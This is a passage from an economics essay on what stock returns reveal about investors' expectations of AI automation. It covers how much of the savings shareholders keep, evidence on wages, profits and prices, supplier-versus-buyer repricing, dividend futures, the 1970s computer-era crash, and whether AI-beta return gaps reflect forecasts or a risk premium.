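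The division changes over time, and φ in the formula is its average over the whole life of the saving, with each year weighted by its present value. At the benchmark's speed, a company that keeps the entire saving for five years and then loses it all to customers has a φ of only 0.08. Keeping it all for ten years gives a φ of 0.21, and for twenty years, 0.46. These figures are low because little of the saving arrives in the first few years and most of a share's value comes from later years. A φ of 0.12 corresponds to about six and a half years. Investors could therefore expect AI to raise profits a great deal this decade and still pay only slightly more for the shares.

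### What earlier technologies did for shareholders

The best-known estimate of how much innovators keep is from William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004). He compared productivity growth in American nonfarm business between 1948 and 2001 with profits above a normal return on capital. He estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the social value of their innovations, and that most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. The innovators' share started at about 7%, and competition eroded it by about 20% a year.

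With a φ of 0.022, the benchmark automation would open a gap of only 0.9%, and even if AI immediately saved all exposed labour cost, the gap would be only 1.4%. With the example's inputs, labour savings therefore cannot explain a 5% gap at such a low φ. Investors in 2022 must have expected exposed companies to keep much more of the savings, or to gain in another way, such as by taking business from competitors.

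The 2.2% may also be a poor guide to φ. It averages half a century of innovation, from patented drugs to office routines that anyone could copy. Nordhaus used totals for the business sector, where one company's gain at another's expense cancels out, but a return gap would include that gain. The estimate also does not show how inventors and users of a technology divide the profit. This matters for AI because the chipmaker, the model developer and the company saving on wages are usually different firms.

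How fast a company's share of the saving shrinks may be more useful to know than the 2.2%. If a company kept the whole saving at first and its share then shrank by 20% a year, φ would be about 0.09 at the benchmark's speed, close to the 0.12 that would reconcile extensive automation with the observed gap.

Shareholders as a group have done much better than Nordhaus's figure might lead readers to expect. Between 1989 and 2017, the real value of American corporate equity per person grew by 7.2% a year, or about sevenfold. *How the Wealth Was Won* (Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson, 2025) estimates that 40% of the increase came from a shift of income towards shareholders, mainly at the expense of workers' pay. Economic growth explains only 25%, a lower price of risk 21% and lower interest rates 14%. From 1952 to 1988, equity values grew only a third as much, and economic growth could account for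 all of the increase.

The 40% is a share of the rise in equity values, so it cannot be used as φ. The two findings are also compatible, because competition can pass the gains from individual innovations on to customers while shareholders' share of total income rises for other reasons, such as workers' weaker bargaining power. But Greenwald and colleagues show that the division of income can change enough to drive share prices for almost three decades. An investor who expects AI to hold down pay might buy companies with large wage bills without expecting them to automate much.

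### Pay, profits and prices since ChatGPT

So far, workers appear to have received little of what AI saves. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked employment records to surveys of 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful. Chatbots saved an average of 3% of working time, but the researchers found no significant change in earnings or recorded hours in any occupation, and could rule out effects larger than 1%. They estimate that workers received 3% to 7% of the productivity gain as higher wages.

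Employers do not seem to plan on sharing much more of the gains from automation with workers. In *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), German tax advisers who learned how much of their profession's work machines could do then expected better financial results, but barely changed the pay rises they were planning. Workers have done better from some earlier innovations. Patrick Kline and colleagues (2019) found that workers received about 30 cents of each dollar that a valuable patent brought their company.

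The remaining 93% to 97% of the Danish gain didn't necessarily go to shareholders. Recorded hours did not fall, so employers saved nothing on wages. They gained only if staff used the time they saved to produce something of value, and some staff may have had an easier day instead.

Company accounts show profits more directly. Ropele and Tagliabracci (2026), in *The economic impact of artificial intelligence*, compared Italian companies that used AI with companies that considered it unimportant to their business, before and after the start of 2023. Profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation rose by 2 percentage points more as a share of sales at the companies that used AI. Value added (what a company has left after paying for materials and services) per employee rose by 5.2% more. Ropele and Tagliabracci found no significant effect on labour cost per employee, total employment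 or the prices companies charged.

Value added consists of labour costs and this measure of profit. If pay per employee really did not change, the entire gain went to the companies, which implies a φ close to 1 for those two years. Labour cost per unit of value added should then have fallen by about 5%, but Ropele and Tagliabracci found no significant change. Their estimates are too imprecise to rule out that workers received part of the gain. The survey also counted cloud computing and robotics as AI and did not ask companies when they had adopted it.

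The Italian companies that used AI expected to pass some of their gains on to customers. Over the next 12 months, they planned to raise their prices by 0.4 percentage points less than the others. If they did this every year, they would give up the 2 points of extra margin within five years. A five-year advantage corresponds to a φ of about 0.08, or somewhat less if the advantage shrinks gradually.

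Large American companies may have to wait for AI to raise their profits. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) scores companies' use of AI from 2016 to 2025 on a scale of 1 to 5. Outside the technology sector, companies in the early stages had net profit margins 2 to 3 percentage points lower than companies that used little or no AI. At the most advanced stage, margins were 12.6 points higher. An effect that large would more than double the profit of a company with a 12% margin, so at least part of the difference is probably due to very profitable companies being able to afford the most advanced AI. Another estimate in the paper is about 5 points.

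Customers may also be gaining in ways that company accounts miss. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 corporate finance executives between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, the executives said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but the changes in revenue and employment they attributed to AI implied a gain of only 0.6%. Lower prices, or better products at the same price, would produce this difference because they benefit customers without adding to revenue. If they explained all of it, customers would have received two thirds of the gain.

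Baslandze and colleagues think it more likely that the revenue is delayed. The executives expected a productivity gain of 3% for 2026, but the changes they expected in revenue and employment implied 1.8%, the gain they had reported for 2025. That pattern fits a delay of about a year better than a permanent transfer to customers. The survey also gives reason to doubt that shareholders gain mainly through lower wage bills, since the executives reported little effect on costs, and productivity gains were most closely related to developing new products and reaching customers.

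American price data suggest that customers have received more of the gains than the Italian study found. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) used US Bureau of Economic Analysis accounts for 61 industries to compare the quarter that use AI most with the rest. In 2022 and 2023, prices in the AI-intensive industries grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than the earlier pattern predicted. Labour's share of costs also fell faster there, while the shares of capital and materials rose.

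A fall of 2% a year would be a very large effect for AI to have had so early. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November 2022, and prices that year rose much more for energy and goods than for the information and professional services that use a lot of AI. Highfill and Samuels do not claim that AI caused the difference. Asia Business Daily's *AI May Boost Consumer Benefits Through Increased Entrepreneurship and Competition* describes some other evidence for lower prices, a paper by the economist Jose Carreño. He finds that AI makes it easier to start companies and lowers prices most in the fields where it is most useful.

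Verschuere and Cameron, who work for a trading firm that may own AI shares, think these results reflect different stages of the same process. They say companies that sell or buy AI are keeping the gains for now. Wages have lagged productivity most in the industries where AI can automate the most tasks. They expect competition to turn profits into lower prices as rivals adopt the same tools, and forecast that AI will eventually lower the overall price level by 7% to 8%. That forecast depends on their model, but the order of events is plausible and would explain why φ looks high in recent accounts and low in Nordhaus's half-century of data.

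### When AI suppliers and buyers move apart

Wang and Chen report that the chipmaker Nvidia had revenue of $81.6 billion in one quarter, including $75.2 billion from data centres. They attribute part of the profits of AI suppliers like Nvidia to bottlenecks, where customers pay more because they have few alternatives. Verschuere and Cameron forecast that the AI industry will eventually earn $500 billion to $700 billion a year from the United States, where they expect AI to add about $2 trillion to output. Suppliers' revenue would equal 25% to 35% of the added output, a somewhat larger share than the $20 in the example above.

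Suppliers may find it hard to keep that much, because the price of a given level of AI performance is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

If the $20 charge in the example fell 13-fold, the supplier would get about $1.50. Most of the saving would go to customers, because rivals would pay the lower price as well. The amount shareholders keep would rise only from $12 to just under $15. Cheaper AI therefore raises φ less than the price drop might suggest, unless the company can keep competitors from getting the lower price too.

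Falling AI prices do not necessarily reduce suppliers' profits, because suppliers' own costs are also falling and customers may respond by using far more AI or moving to better, more expensive models. Nvidia reached record revenue while AI prices were falling sharply.

Investors have twice suddenly had to consider whether suppliers would keep their profits. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that could compete with the best American ones, had apparently cost far less to develop and was free to download. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell by 17% and it lost almost $600 billion in value, at the time the largest one-day loss by a company in American stock market history. Shares in Meta, Apple and Salesforce, which stood to benefit from cheaper AI, rose. Alphabet and Microsoft fell, perhaps because they sell AI services as well as buying chips.

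This is roughly what should happen if investors decide that suppliers will keep less of the gains and buyers more. However, the listed buyers gained much less than Nvidia lost. Investors may have expected competition to make the buyers pass most of the benefit on to their customers, or concluded that the world would need fewer chips.

The second episode began when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development on Saturday, September 12, 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed the call. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that on the following Monday morning, an index of semiconductor shares fell almost 6% and Nvidia fell more than 3%. Alphabet rose almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon fell about 1.6%.

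Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, the large buyers could stop building data centres and collect the returns on what they already had. Their revenue could keep growing while their spending fell. Chipmakers would lose revenue, because their revenue comes from that spending. The evidence is from one morning, when oil was above $108 a barrel and the yield on ten-year government bonds had reached 5%, so AI was not investors' only concern.

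Chipmakers fell and some of their largest customers rose on both occasions, although cheaper AI could speed up automation and a slowdown would delay it. The return on a group of "AI stocks" therefore depends on its mix of chipmakers and customers. If a quarter of the group's value is in chipmakers that fall by 6% and the rest is in customers that rise by 2%, the group's return is zero, even though investors have revalued every company in it. Neither episode shows how much of its own savings an insurer or a retailer would keep, because the large customers here also build AI for others.

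### The range of φ and differences between companies

A reasonable range for φ is about 0.1 to 0.5. At the benchmark's speed, if φ were below about 0.1, exposed companies would have to save more than their entire exposed labour cost to produce a 5% gap. If φ were above 0.5, they would have to keep the whole saving for more than twenty years, which few can expect when their rivals can buy the same tools. In the Italian accounts, φ appears to be near 1, but only for two years. Within the 0.1 to 0.5 range, a 5% gap could mean that investors expect AI to save anywhere from 19% of exposed labour cost to nearly all of it.

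These figures assume that both groups of companies keep the same share. If they keep different shares, the formula becomes

gap in value = (s·c/m) · λ/(k + λ) · (φ_H·x_H − φ_L·x_L)

where x_H and x_L are the exposed shares of labour cost at the more and less exposed company, and φ_H and φ_L are the shares of the saving that their shareholders keep. In the benchmark, x_H is 45% and x_L is 20%. If the more exposed company keeps 12% of its saving and the less exposed one keeps 27%, the gap is zero, even though AI saves 80% of exposed labour cost at both. Conversely, two companies that both have 45% exposure would be 5 points apart if one kept 20% and the other just over 13%.

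Such differences are likely. Adams, Liu and Miller (2026), in *Who Uses AI for Pricing?*, used job advertisements to identify companies that set prices with AI. Larger and more productive companies were more likely to do so, and adopters later grew faster and became more profitable. A company that uses AI to find out how much its customers will pay can keep more of any saving. But if AI attracts new competitors mainly to the fields where it is most useful, as Carreño's paper suggests, the most exposed companies may keep the least. The software companies whose shares investors sold in early 2026 seem to have been in that position.

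Direct competition complicates the comparison further. In a standard model of competition, N companies of equal size sell the same product, each decides how much to sell, and demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. If a company makes a small saving S on its current output, its profit rises by

[2/(N + 1)] · (N·S − the combined savings of its rivals)

If four companies each save $100, each company's profit rises by $40. If only one of them saves $100, its profit rises by $160 because it also takes business from its rivals, and each rival's profit falls by $40. In both cases, and for any number of companies, the difference between two companies' gains is twice the difference between their savings. In an industry with 16 such companies, shareholders keep only about 12% of a saving that every company makes, but a company that saves $10 more than a rival still gains $20 more from AI.

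Competition can therefore explain a small return gap between software companies and retailers, since each group may lose its savings to its own customers, but it is a much weaker explanation for a small gap between rivals. In the ChatGPT study, the gaps within industries were about as large as the gap across all companies. If the exposed shares of two direct rivals differed by only 10 points, the benchmark saving in this model would produce a return gap of roughly 33%. Many companies in the same industry sell different products or serve different places, which would reduce that figure, but probably not to 5%. Workers or AI suppliers could also take most of the saving before competition starts, though the Danish pay data and the falling price of AI make that unlikely. The small gaps between close competitors in late 2022 are therefore better evidence that ChatGPT's release led investors to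 expect only modest or distant additional savings.

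## Whether return gaps can tell how fast from how far

A small saving that arrives soon and a large one that arrives late can justify the same share price, because the conversion formula multiplies the final gain in profit by the delay factor λ/(k + λ). We therefore cannot infer both the extent and the speed of automation from one observed gap. The table uses the two hypothetical companies again, with k at 0.04. The gains are the extra profit that the more exposed company's shareholders expect it to make, relative to the other company.

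| | Small gain soon | Large gain late |
|---|---|---|
| Final gain in profit | 6% | 15% |
| Speed (λ) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Time until half is in place | 3.5 years | 35 years |
| Gap in value today | 5% | 5% |
| Gain in profit after 5 years | 3.79% | 1.43% |
| Gain in profit after 10 years | 5.19% | 2.72% |

Profit forecasts for two dates would separate the cases. If savings build up as the formula assumes, the ten-year gain (G₁₀) divided by the five-year gain (G₅) equals 1 + exp(−5λ), which is 1.37 in the first case and 1.90 in the second. Someone who had both forecasts could therefore calculate

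λ = −ln(G₁₀/G₅ − 1)/5 and final gain = G₅/[1 − exp(−5λ)]

When change is slow, the method is very sensitive to small differences in the forecasts, because a slow process looks almost like a straight line in its first ten years. If the ten-year forecast in the second column were 2.80% instead of 2.72%, the implied final gain would more than double. Combining the price gap with a single five-year forecast is less sensitive. With the gap at 5%, lowering the five-year forecast from 1.43% to 1.33% raises the implied final gain only from 15% to 18%. Either way, the result is a forecast of shareholders' profit, and converting it to labour saved requires the retained share.

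Small changes in timing are especially hard to detect. When k is 0.04, bringing all the savings forward by one year raises their present value by only about 4%. Borri and colleagues found that stocks with high AI betas beat those with low AI betas by 1.7% over the five days around releases of leading models. In the benchmark for rapid automation, where the extra savings are worth 42% of the company's value, getting them a year earlier would also add 1.7% to that value. Raising the final saving from 80% to 83% of exposed labour cost, with no change in speed, would add about the same amount. The match with the observed 1.7% is a coincidence, since the AI beta does not measure exposed labour cost, but after any release a return gap could reflect either faster automation or a larger final saving.

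### Profits more than ten years away

Goldman Sachs estimated that terminal value makes up about 75% of the value of the S&P 500, according to an April Reuters article, *AI fears drive US stock investors to rethink long-term growth bets* (Siddarth S, 2026). The share was close to a 25-year high, and Goldman compared it with the dotcom boom, when investors were also increasingly optimistic about long-run growth.

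Goldman also estimated that each one-point fall in assumed long-run growth would cut the combined enterprise value of S&P 500 companies (the value of their shares plus their net debt) by about 15%. The cut would be about 29% for fast-growing companies and 10% for slow-growing ones. The Gordon growth model gives a similar result. If a company grows at a constant rate and three quarters of its value comes from profits after year ten, investors must require a return about 3 points above its growth rate. Lowering growth by one point after year ten then reduces the company's value by nearly a fifth, even though profits in the first ten years don't change.

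If investors lowered their long-run growth forecast by one percentage point for every company, fast-growing stocks would fall about 29% and slow-growing ones about 10%, a difference of 19 points. A researcher whose exposed group contained more of the fast growers could mistake the resulting return gap for an effect of AI exposure.

Share prices also depend little on when a loss of profits begins. If shares in the same constant-growth company fall by 10%, investors could be expecting it to lose 11% of its profits from the third year onwards, 13% from the eleventh or 18% from the twenty-first. An expected loss that starts in the late 2040s can therefore lower today's share price almost as much as one that starts in 2029.

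This explains how software shares could fall so far in February while companies were raising their profit guidance for the current year and the next. In *It's been a software horror show*, Chisholm (2026) quotes Citigroup strategist Scott Chronert as saying that investors were asking what these companies would look like in three, five or ten years. He estimated that prices already reflected a cut of at least 10% in the companies' terminal value, but not yet 20%.

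That estimate is hard to reconcile with the size of the fall. A fund of software shares was 31% below its peak at the time. If terminal value was three quarters of the price, a 10% cut in terminal value would lower the price by only 7.5%, and a 31% fall would require a cut of about 41%. Either the peak price was well above Citigroup's valuation, or investors had also lowered their forecasts of profits within the next ten years, which would mean that they expected disruption soon.

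Long-run profits matter most to the share price, but companies rarely say anything about them that would settle such questions. Only 5% of S&P 500 companies discussed financial measures more than five years ahead in recent earnings calls, according to Goldman. Marius Guenzel, a finance professor, told Knowledge at Wharton that researchers know much less about long-run beliefs than about forecasts for the next few quarters or years.

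### Forecasts, futures and options

Analysts usually forecast profits for each of the next few years and add a single long-term growth rate. Eisfeldt and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, forecasts of 2023 earnings rose by 2.6% for each standard deviation of task exposure, but share prices rose by only 1.7%. No value of λ can produce that combination. In the formula, the rise in a company's value is a weighted average of its profit gains in all future years, and those gains only grow, so the first year's gain must be below the average. Investors may have expected competitors to erode the gain later. More likely, the analysts were reacting to later news, since they had months longer to respond.

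In February 2026, Dhillon compared analysts' forecasts with the fall in software shares. Analysts had raised their forecasts of 2026 earnings by an average of 3.4% for the companies they had become most positive about. They had cut them by 2.1% for the companies they had become most negative about, far less than the shares had fallen. Dhillon asks whether investors had overreacted or analysts were too slow, and suggests that investors may have been anticipating cuts in company guidance. Forecasts for 2026 cannot show which if the feared losses start in 2030. The calculation above needs separate profit forecasts for about five and ten years ahead, sorted by exposure, and neither comparison provides them.

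Dividend futures come closer to pricing each year separately. Each contract pays its buyer an amount based on the dividends that companies in an index pay in a particular year. *The growing divide between equity indices and dividend futures*, published by CME Group, which runs the market, reports that the S&P 500 had risen by 275% since 2016, while the present value of the dividends that investors expected over the next decade had risen by only 56%. The obvious reading is that investors attribute most of the extra value to dividends more than ten years away.

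CME Group's more mundane explanation is that technology companies, which pay out little of their profit as dividends, have become a much larger part of the index. A comparison of two other indices has the same problem. Between April 2022 and 2026, the Nasdaq 100, which is dominated by large technology companies, rose by 105%, while the present value of its expected dividends rose by 53%. For the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, the figures were 44% and 33%. Relative to expected dividends, the Nasdaq 100 therefore became 34% more expensive and the Russell 2000 only 8%. This would be consistent with investors expecting technology companies' gains from AI to come far in the future, but the Nasdaq companies mostly sell technology, and the period begins seven months before ChatGPT's release.

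The futures are also biased forecasts. CME Group's *Why are investors ebullient about equities but dour over dividends* finds that S&P 500 companies have paid more than the futures implied in almost every year since trading began in 2015, the exception being the pandemic year of 2020. It attributes the low prices largely to banks and market makers hedging other products. In 2026 the futures implied that S&P 500 dividends would shrink after inflation, which probably reflects this hedging more than expectations about AI. Even accurate dividend forecasts could miss a rapid change in how people work, because the internet boom of the late 1990s did not bring very fast dividend growth until the 2010s.

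Long-dated options could help show which years traders are most uncertain about. An option becomes more valuable when traders expect larger price swings before it expires, so the prices of options with different expiry dates show how much volatility traders expect over each period. In CME Group's *Innovations in managing US dividend exposures*, this volatility averages 4.1% for options on S&P 500 dividends that expire in December 2026, 9.9% for 2027, 11.0% for 2028 and 12.9% for 2029. Most of the increase is between 2026 and 2027, probably because much of the current year's dividend is already known. The figures also do not show whether traders expect AI to raise or lower dividends.

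Dividend futures and options cover whole indices, so a researcher cannot sort them by companies' exposure to AI. Options on individual companies would allow that, but they seldom last longer than about three years. No published study appears to have used either kind of contract to estimate when investors expect more exposed companies to automate.

The order in which investors reprice industries also doesn't show when they expect AI to automate each one. In the February selloff, four industries from insurance to logistics fell on consecutive days, mostly after product announcements, so the order mostly reflects when those products were announced.

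*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examines share prices after announcements between January and March about AI agents, including agents that can modernise old software. Share prices reacted most at companies that sell services for old computer systems, and less at financial companies that rely on such systems. This fits the idea that AI threatens the sellers' revenue directly, while the users save costs but may have to share the savings. The reactions are useful evidence about which companies investors expect to lose out, but both groups' share prices could react on the same day to changes that investors expect many years apart.

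### The computer revolution as a test

The arrival of computers is a past case with a known outcome. Intel had developed its second computer chip by late 1972, and within two years people could buy affordable personal computers, though without a screen or keyboard. American share prices collapsed over the same period. *Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic 2000) reports that the value of the stock market fell from 113% of GDP in 1968 to 45% in 1974 and stayed there for ten years.

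*The IT Revolution and the Stock Market* (Greenwood and Jovanovic, 1999) argues that these events were connected. Investors marked down established companies because they expected information technology (IT) to displace the older technologies those companies relied on. The companies that would profit from IT were still private or did not exist yet, so their gains were missing from the stock market. Microsoft, for example, did not list its shares until 1986. By 1996 the market was worth 132% of GDP, and companies already listed in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise since 1981.

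Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001) argue in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* that investors foresaw in the early 1970s that new firms would bring in information technology after the mid-1980s. They argue that share prices fell immediately as a result, more than ten years before those firms brought it in.

Jovanovic gives several reasons to believe this. IT-intensive industries suffered the largest falls in 1973 and 1974, while industries that used a lot of oil did no worse than others, although oil prices had soared. The price-earnings ratio of the S&P 500 also fell from 19.5 to 7.5 in two years. An oil shock should have hurt current earnings more than distant ones, which would have raised the ratio. Worries about distant profits would have lowered it, though so would a higher required return.

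Pastor and Veronesi (2005), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, agree that old companies lose value after a major invention, but attribute this mainly to the cost and risk of adopting the technology on a large scale. They are more cautious about timing, because researchers study technologies that they know succeeded, whereas investors at the time did not know which ones would. In their model, the resulting price patterns can be seen afterwards but not predicted. For example, the model implies that large-scale adoption of the internet became certain in 2002, when technology shares reached their low and their volatility peaked, but an investor in 2000 could not have predicted that date.

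*The Information Technology Revolution and the Puzzling Trends in Tobin's average q* (Peralta-Alva, 2005) challenges the computer explanation of the 1970s crash, using a standard growth model. Tobin's q is the market value of companies divided by the cost of replacing their buildings and equipment, and it fell by about half in 1973 and 1974. In the model, q can stay below one only while companies have too much old equipment and buy no more of it. News about a future technology could therefore explain the slump only if companies stopped investing in existing technology until the new one arrived. With realistic inputs, companies in the model keep investing, and the news has no effect on q.

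If the better technology actually arrives in the model, share values can fall as far as they did in the 1970s, but investment then doubles and the economy booms, whereas the American economy stagnated. Peralta-Alva gets a better fit by combining the arrival of IT with the slowdown in productivity growth in older technologies, which together explain a 20% fall in share values.

Alpanda and Peralta-Alva (2007), in *Oil Crisis, Energy-Saving Technological Change and the Stock Market Crash of 1973-74*, propose that high energy prices made old equipment obsolete by encouraging companies to develop more energy-efficient machines. Their model produces a 24% fall in the stock market, nearly half of the actual fall. They confirm that energy-intensive industries did not suffer the largest falls, but industries that later cut their energy costs most tended to fall further. This correlation is weak (0.28)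 and gives their explanation only modest support. Computers may well have caused part of the crash, but probably not most of it.

When investors recognised the change is also uncertain. Greenwood and Jovanovic put the start of the decline in the late 1960s. *The Information Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2000), an earlier version of the second study, assumes rather than finds that investors anticipated the revolution by early 1973.

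Suppose an investor in 1973 had found that shares in IT-intensive companies had lost 30% relative to the rest. With k at 0.04, that gap could have meant a 30% loss of profit starting at once, a 45% loss starting in ten years or the loss of all profit after thirty years. The investor would have learned which established companies other investors expected to suffer, but could not have inferred the mid-1980s from the gap alone. A portfolio of listed stocks also could not have contained Microsoft, which was founded in 1975.

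The gap would also have excluded the large part of the crash that was common to all broad industries. Peralta-Alva reports that each lost at least 30% of its market value between 1972 and 1974. Prices in 1974 also did not reflect all the relevant news. Over the next eight years, small companies outperformed the S&P 500 by a factor of nearly four, which Jovanovic attributes to large companies' resistance to the new technology.

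Market values stayed low for a decade after 1974, but software shares were back at their highs for the year by October 2026 (Sunil, 2026, *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*). Such a quick reversal suggests that many investors held the February forecast without much conviction, though even a lasting fall would not have shown how soon they expected the disruption.

### What executives expect by 2028

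Surveys can ask about particular years directly. In the May 2026 version of their study, Baslandze and colleagues report that the 734 executives they surveyed expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, or about 500,000 jobs (95% confidence interval: 262,000 to 741,000). Large companies expected to cut 0.7% of their jobs on average, while small ones expected slight growth. Half of the companies said AI would not replace any roles or responsibilities.

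The executives expected a larger change in the kind of work people do. They thought the share of employees in routine clerical jobs would fall by more than 2 percentage points by 2028, and that engineers, data analysts and other technical staff would make up part of the difference.

The benchmark's speed is hard to reconcile with these forecasts. In the benchmark, AI eventually saves an average of 26% of labour cost at the two companies, and 4.7% of labour cost is saved after one year. If the eventual saving were still 26% but only 0.4% of labour cost were saved after one year, λ would be about 0.015, and half of the eventual saving would take about 45 years to arrive.

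Employment probably understates the labour saved, because companies can keep their staff and produce more. If the first year's saving is instead set to the 1.8% productivity gain implied by the executives' forecasts for 2026, λ rises to 0.07 and the halfway date moves forward to about ten years away. But 1.8% probably overstates the labour saved, since the gains came mainly from new products and reaching customers.

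Executives who expected little automation in the end would have given the same answer about 2026, because a final saving of just 2.2%, arriving at the benchmark's speed, also comes to 0.4% in the first year. A forecast for the end of 2027 would hardly have helped distinguish this case from large, slow automation, since the saving would be 0.73% in the small, fast case and 0.79% in the large, slow one.

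The survey closed in mid-January 2026, shortly before the February selloff. The executives and the investors did not necessarily disagree, because the executives were looking ahead to 2028 at the latest, while the terminal value of a share in early 2026 rests on profits after early 2036. Baslandze and colleagues found that finance executives' one-year forecasts of sales, prices and wages had closely matched what later happened at their companies. They consider forecasts beyond one year difficult even in normal times, and AI makes them harder. Yet the small, fast case and the large, slow case would be easy to tell apart only over a longer period. By the end of 2035, AI would have saved 1.9% of labour cost in the first case and 3.7% in the second.

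## Whether a return gap reflects changed forecasts or payment for risk

Borri and colleagues found a return gap of 60.4 basis points a week from March 2024 to March 2026. The gap could come from changed forecasts, payment for risk or luck, and only changed forecasts are evidence about expected automation.

### How the weekly portfolio works

Borri and colleagues start with usage data from OpenRouter, covering 380 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from January 2024 to April 2026. Weekly use grew from 11.4 billion tokens to 15.6 trillion over that period. OpenRouter handles only about 2% of the world's AI use, and its customers probably include an unusually large share of developers.

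For each week, the researchers calculate the growth in tokens, in dollars spent and in active users. They put the three growth rates on a common scale and combine them into one number, the AI factor:

AI factor = 0.665 × token growth + 0.559 × spending growth + 0.496 × user growth

The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the single combination of several series that captures the most of their movement. Here, that combination captures 56.5% of the movement.

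A stock's AI beta is β(AI) in the following equation, which they fit to its returns over the preceding 13 weeks:

stock's return = α + β(AI) × AI factor + β(market) × market return + unexplained part

Buying the top fifth of stocks and shorting the bottom fifth, with a new ranking every week, gave them 108 weekly returns.

On average, the top group earned 0.44% a week more than safe short-term debt, and the bottom group earned 0.16% a week less. The gap's t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) is 2.85, and values above about 2 are unlikely to arise by chance. The standard adjustments in the table remove the return explained by the portfolio's exposure to the market and to company size, valuation, profitability, investment and momentum (the tendency of stocks that have recently done well to keep doing well).

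| Version of the portfolio | Weekly gap (basis points) | t-statistic | Gap after standard adjustments | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies weighted by value | 60.4 | 2.85 | 52.6 | 2.44 |
| Companies weighted equally | 29.3 | 1.89 | 18.9 | 1.25 |
| AI betas that control for technology shares | 48.7 | 2.50 | 37.6 | 2.02 |
| AI betas that control for semiconductor shares | 35.0 | 1.75 | 26.0 | 1.29 |

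The gap remains at 54.1 basis points when the researchers compare companies only with others in the same industry, so it does not just reflect the boom in technology shares. However, it halves when small companies count as much as large ones, and it shrinks by more than 40% when the AI betas control for semiconductor shares. After the standard adjustments, neither of these smaller gaps is clearly different from zero.

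The gap is also smaller abroad. In developed markets outside the United States it averages 10.0 basis points a week, with a t-statistic of 2.52. These foreign portfolios weight companies equally, so the comparable US figure is 29.3 basis points, not 60.4. The gap is 5.0 basis points in emerging markets and negative among mainland Chinese shares, but neither result is statistically significant.

### Payment for risk

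Many investors already depend on AI's success because they own technology shares or work for companies that prosper when AI does. Stocks with high AI betas fall when AI disappoints, adding to these investors' losses, so they buy them only if they offer a higher average return.

The estimated betas imply that when the AI factor is one standard deviation above normal, the average stock in the top group returns about 6.2 percentage points more than the average stock in the bottom group. If investors require an extra 0.097% a week for each point of this sensitivity, the return gap is 0.604% a week. This calculation doesn't depend on how much work investors expect AI to automate. Investors who expect AI to save 10% of exposed labour cost could require the same extra return as investors who expect it to save 50%, if both groups were equally worried about setbacks. The gap would then measure how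 much investors dislike bad news about AI, and we could learn almost nothing from it about their forecasts.

But a risk premium of 31% a year is hard to believe. A t-statistic of 2.85 over 108 weeks implies that the portfolio's return had a volatility of about 16% a year, so its owners earned almost two points of return for each point of volatility. The American stock market has historically returned less than half a point. Professional investors would have had a strong reason to buy the top group until its prices rose enough to bring down its average return.

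Other estimates of AI's effect on required returns are much smaller. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer the likely size of an AI boom from the capital spending of five large technology companies. In their model, uncertainty about further booms raises the extra return that investors require on shares by about 3 percentage points a year. That figure is for the whole stock market, so a gap between two groups of stocks could be larger, but probably not ten times as large.

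Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Firms' Systematic Risk*, compared American companies by how much their share of AI workers grew between 2010 and 2018. Companies whose share grew by one standard deviation more had a market beta that rose by 0.05 more. If investors require 6% a year for holding the whole market, the extra 0.05 adds only 0.3 percentage points to the return they require. The beta also rose twice as much on days when the market did well (0.08) as on days when it did badly (0.04), and investors require less return for upside risk. These results support the idea that AI changes a company's risk, but they cannot explain a gap of 52.6 basis points that remains after adjusting for market risk.

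The earlier returns of the two groups do not fit the risk explanation well either. A stock that becomes riskier should first fall in price, yet stocks in the top group had typically gained 13.8% over most of the previous year, compared with 3.4% for the bottom group. Good news about profits may have outweighed the effect of higher risk, but that would mean forecasts had changed.

### Shares as insurance against AI

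Concern about risk can also lower the average return on AI stocks. In Chen's model, investors buy these stocks as insurance against a sudden AI advance, so they pay a high price and accept a low average return even if they do not expect high profits.

The high price has two causes. When the advance comes, the dividends of AI companies rise to 3.2 times their previous level, while those of other companies rise by only 20%. A dollar is also worth more to people who have just lost a quarter of their consumption. With the risk aversion Chen assumes, it is worth 1/0.75⁴, or about 3.2 times as much as before.

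With a 1% yearly chance of the advance, AI stocks cost 26.5 times their dividends and other stocks 13.3 times. Most of the difference comes from AI stocks' value as insurance. If a dollar were worth the same to investors before and after the advance, AI stocks would cost about 11.8 times their dividends and other stocks 9.7 times, a ratio of about 1.2 instead of 2. An analyst who attributed the whole price difference to expected profits would greatly overestimate what investors think AI companies will earn.

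The model also implies that investors who hold AI stocks as insurance earn less in a year without the advance, about 5.8% compared with about 9.7% on other stocks. The return gap in ordinary weeks should therefore be negative, but Borri and colleagues found a positive one.

A growing demand for insurance could explain a positive gap for a while. If investors raised the chance of the advance from 0.5% to 1% a year, AI stocks in the model would rise by 71% and other stocks by 20%. Investors would mainly have changed their forecast of a disaster for themselves, and prices would respond about three times as strongly as the change in probability alone would justify. Chen warns that one of the paper's propositions is wrong as written, but it concerns whether households would block AI development, so the pricing argument does not depend on it.

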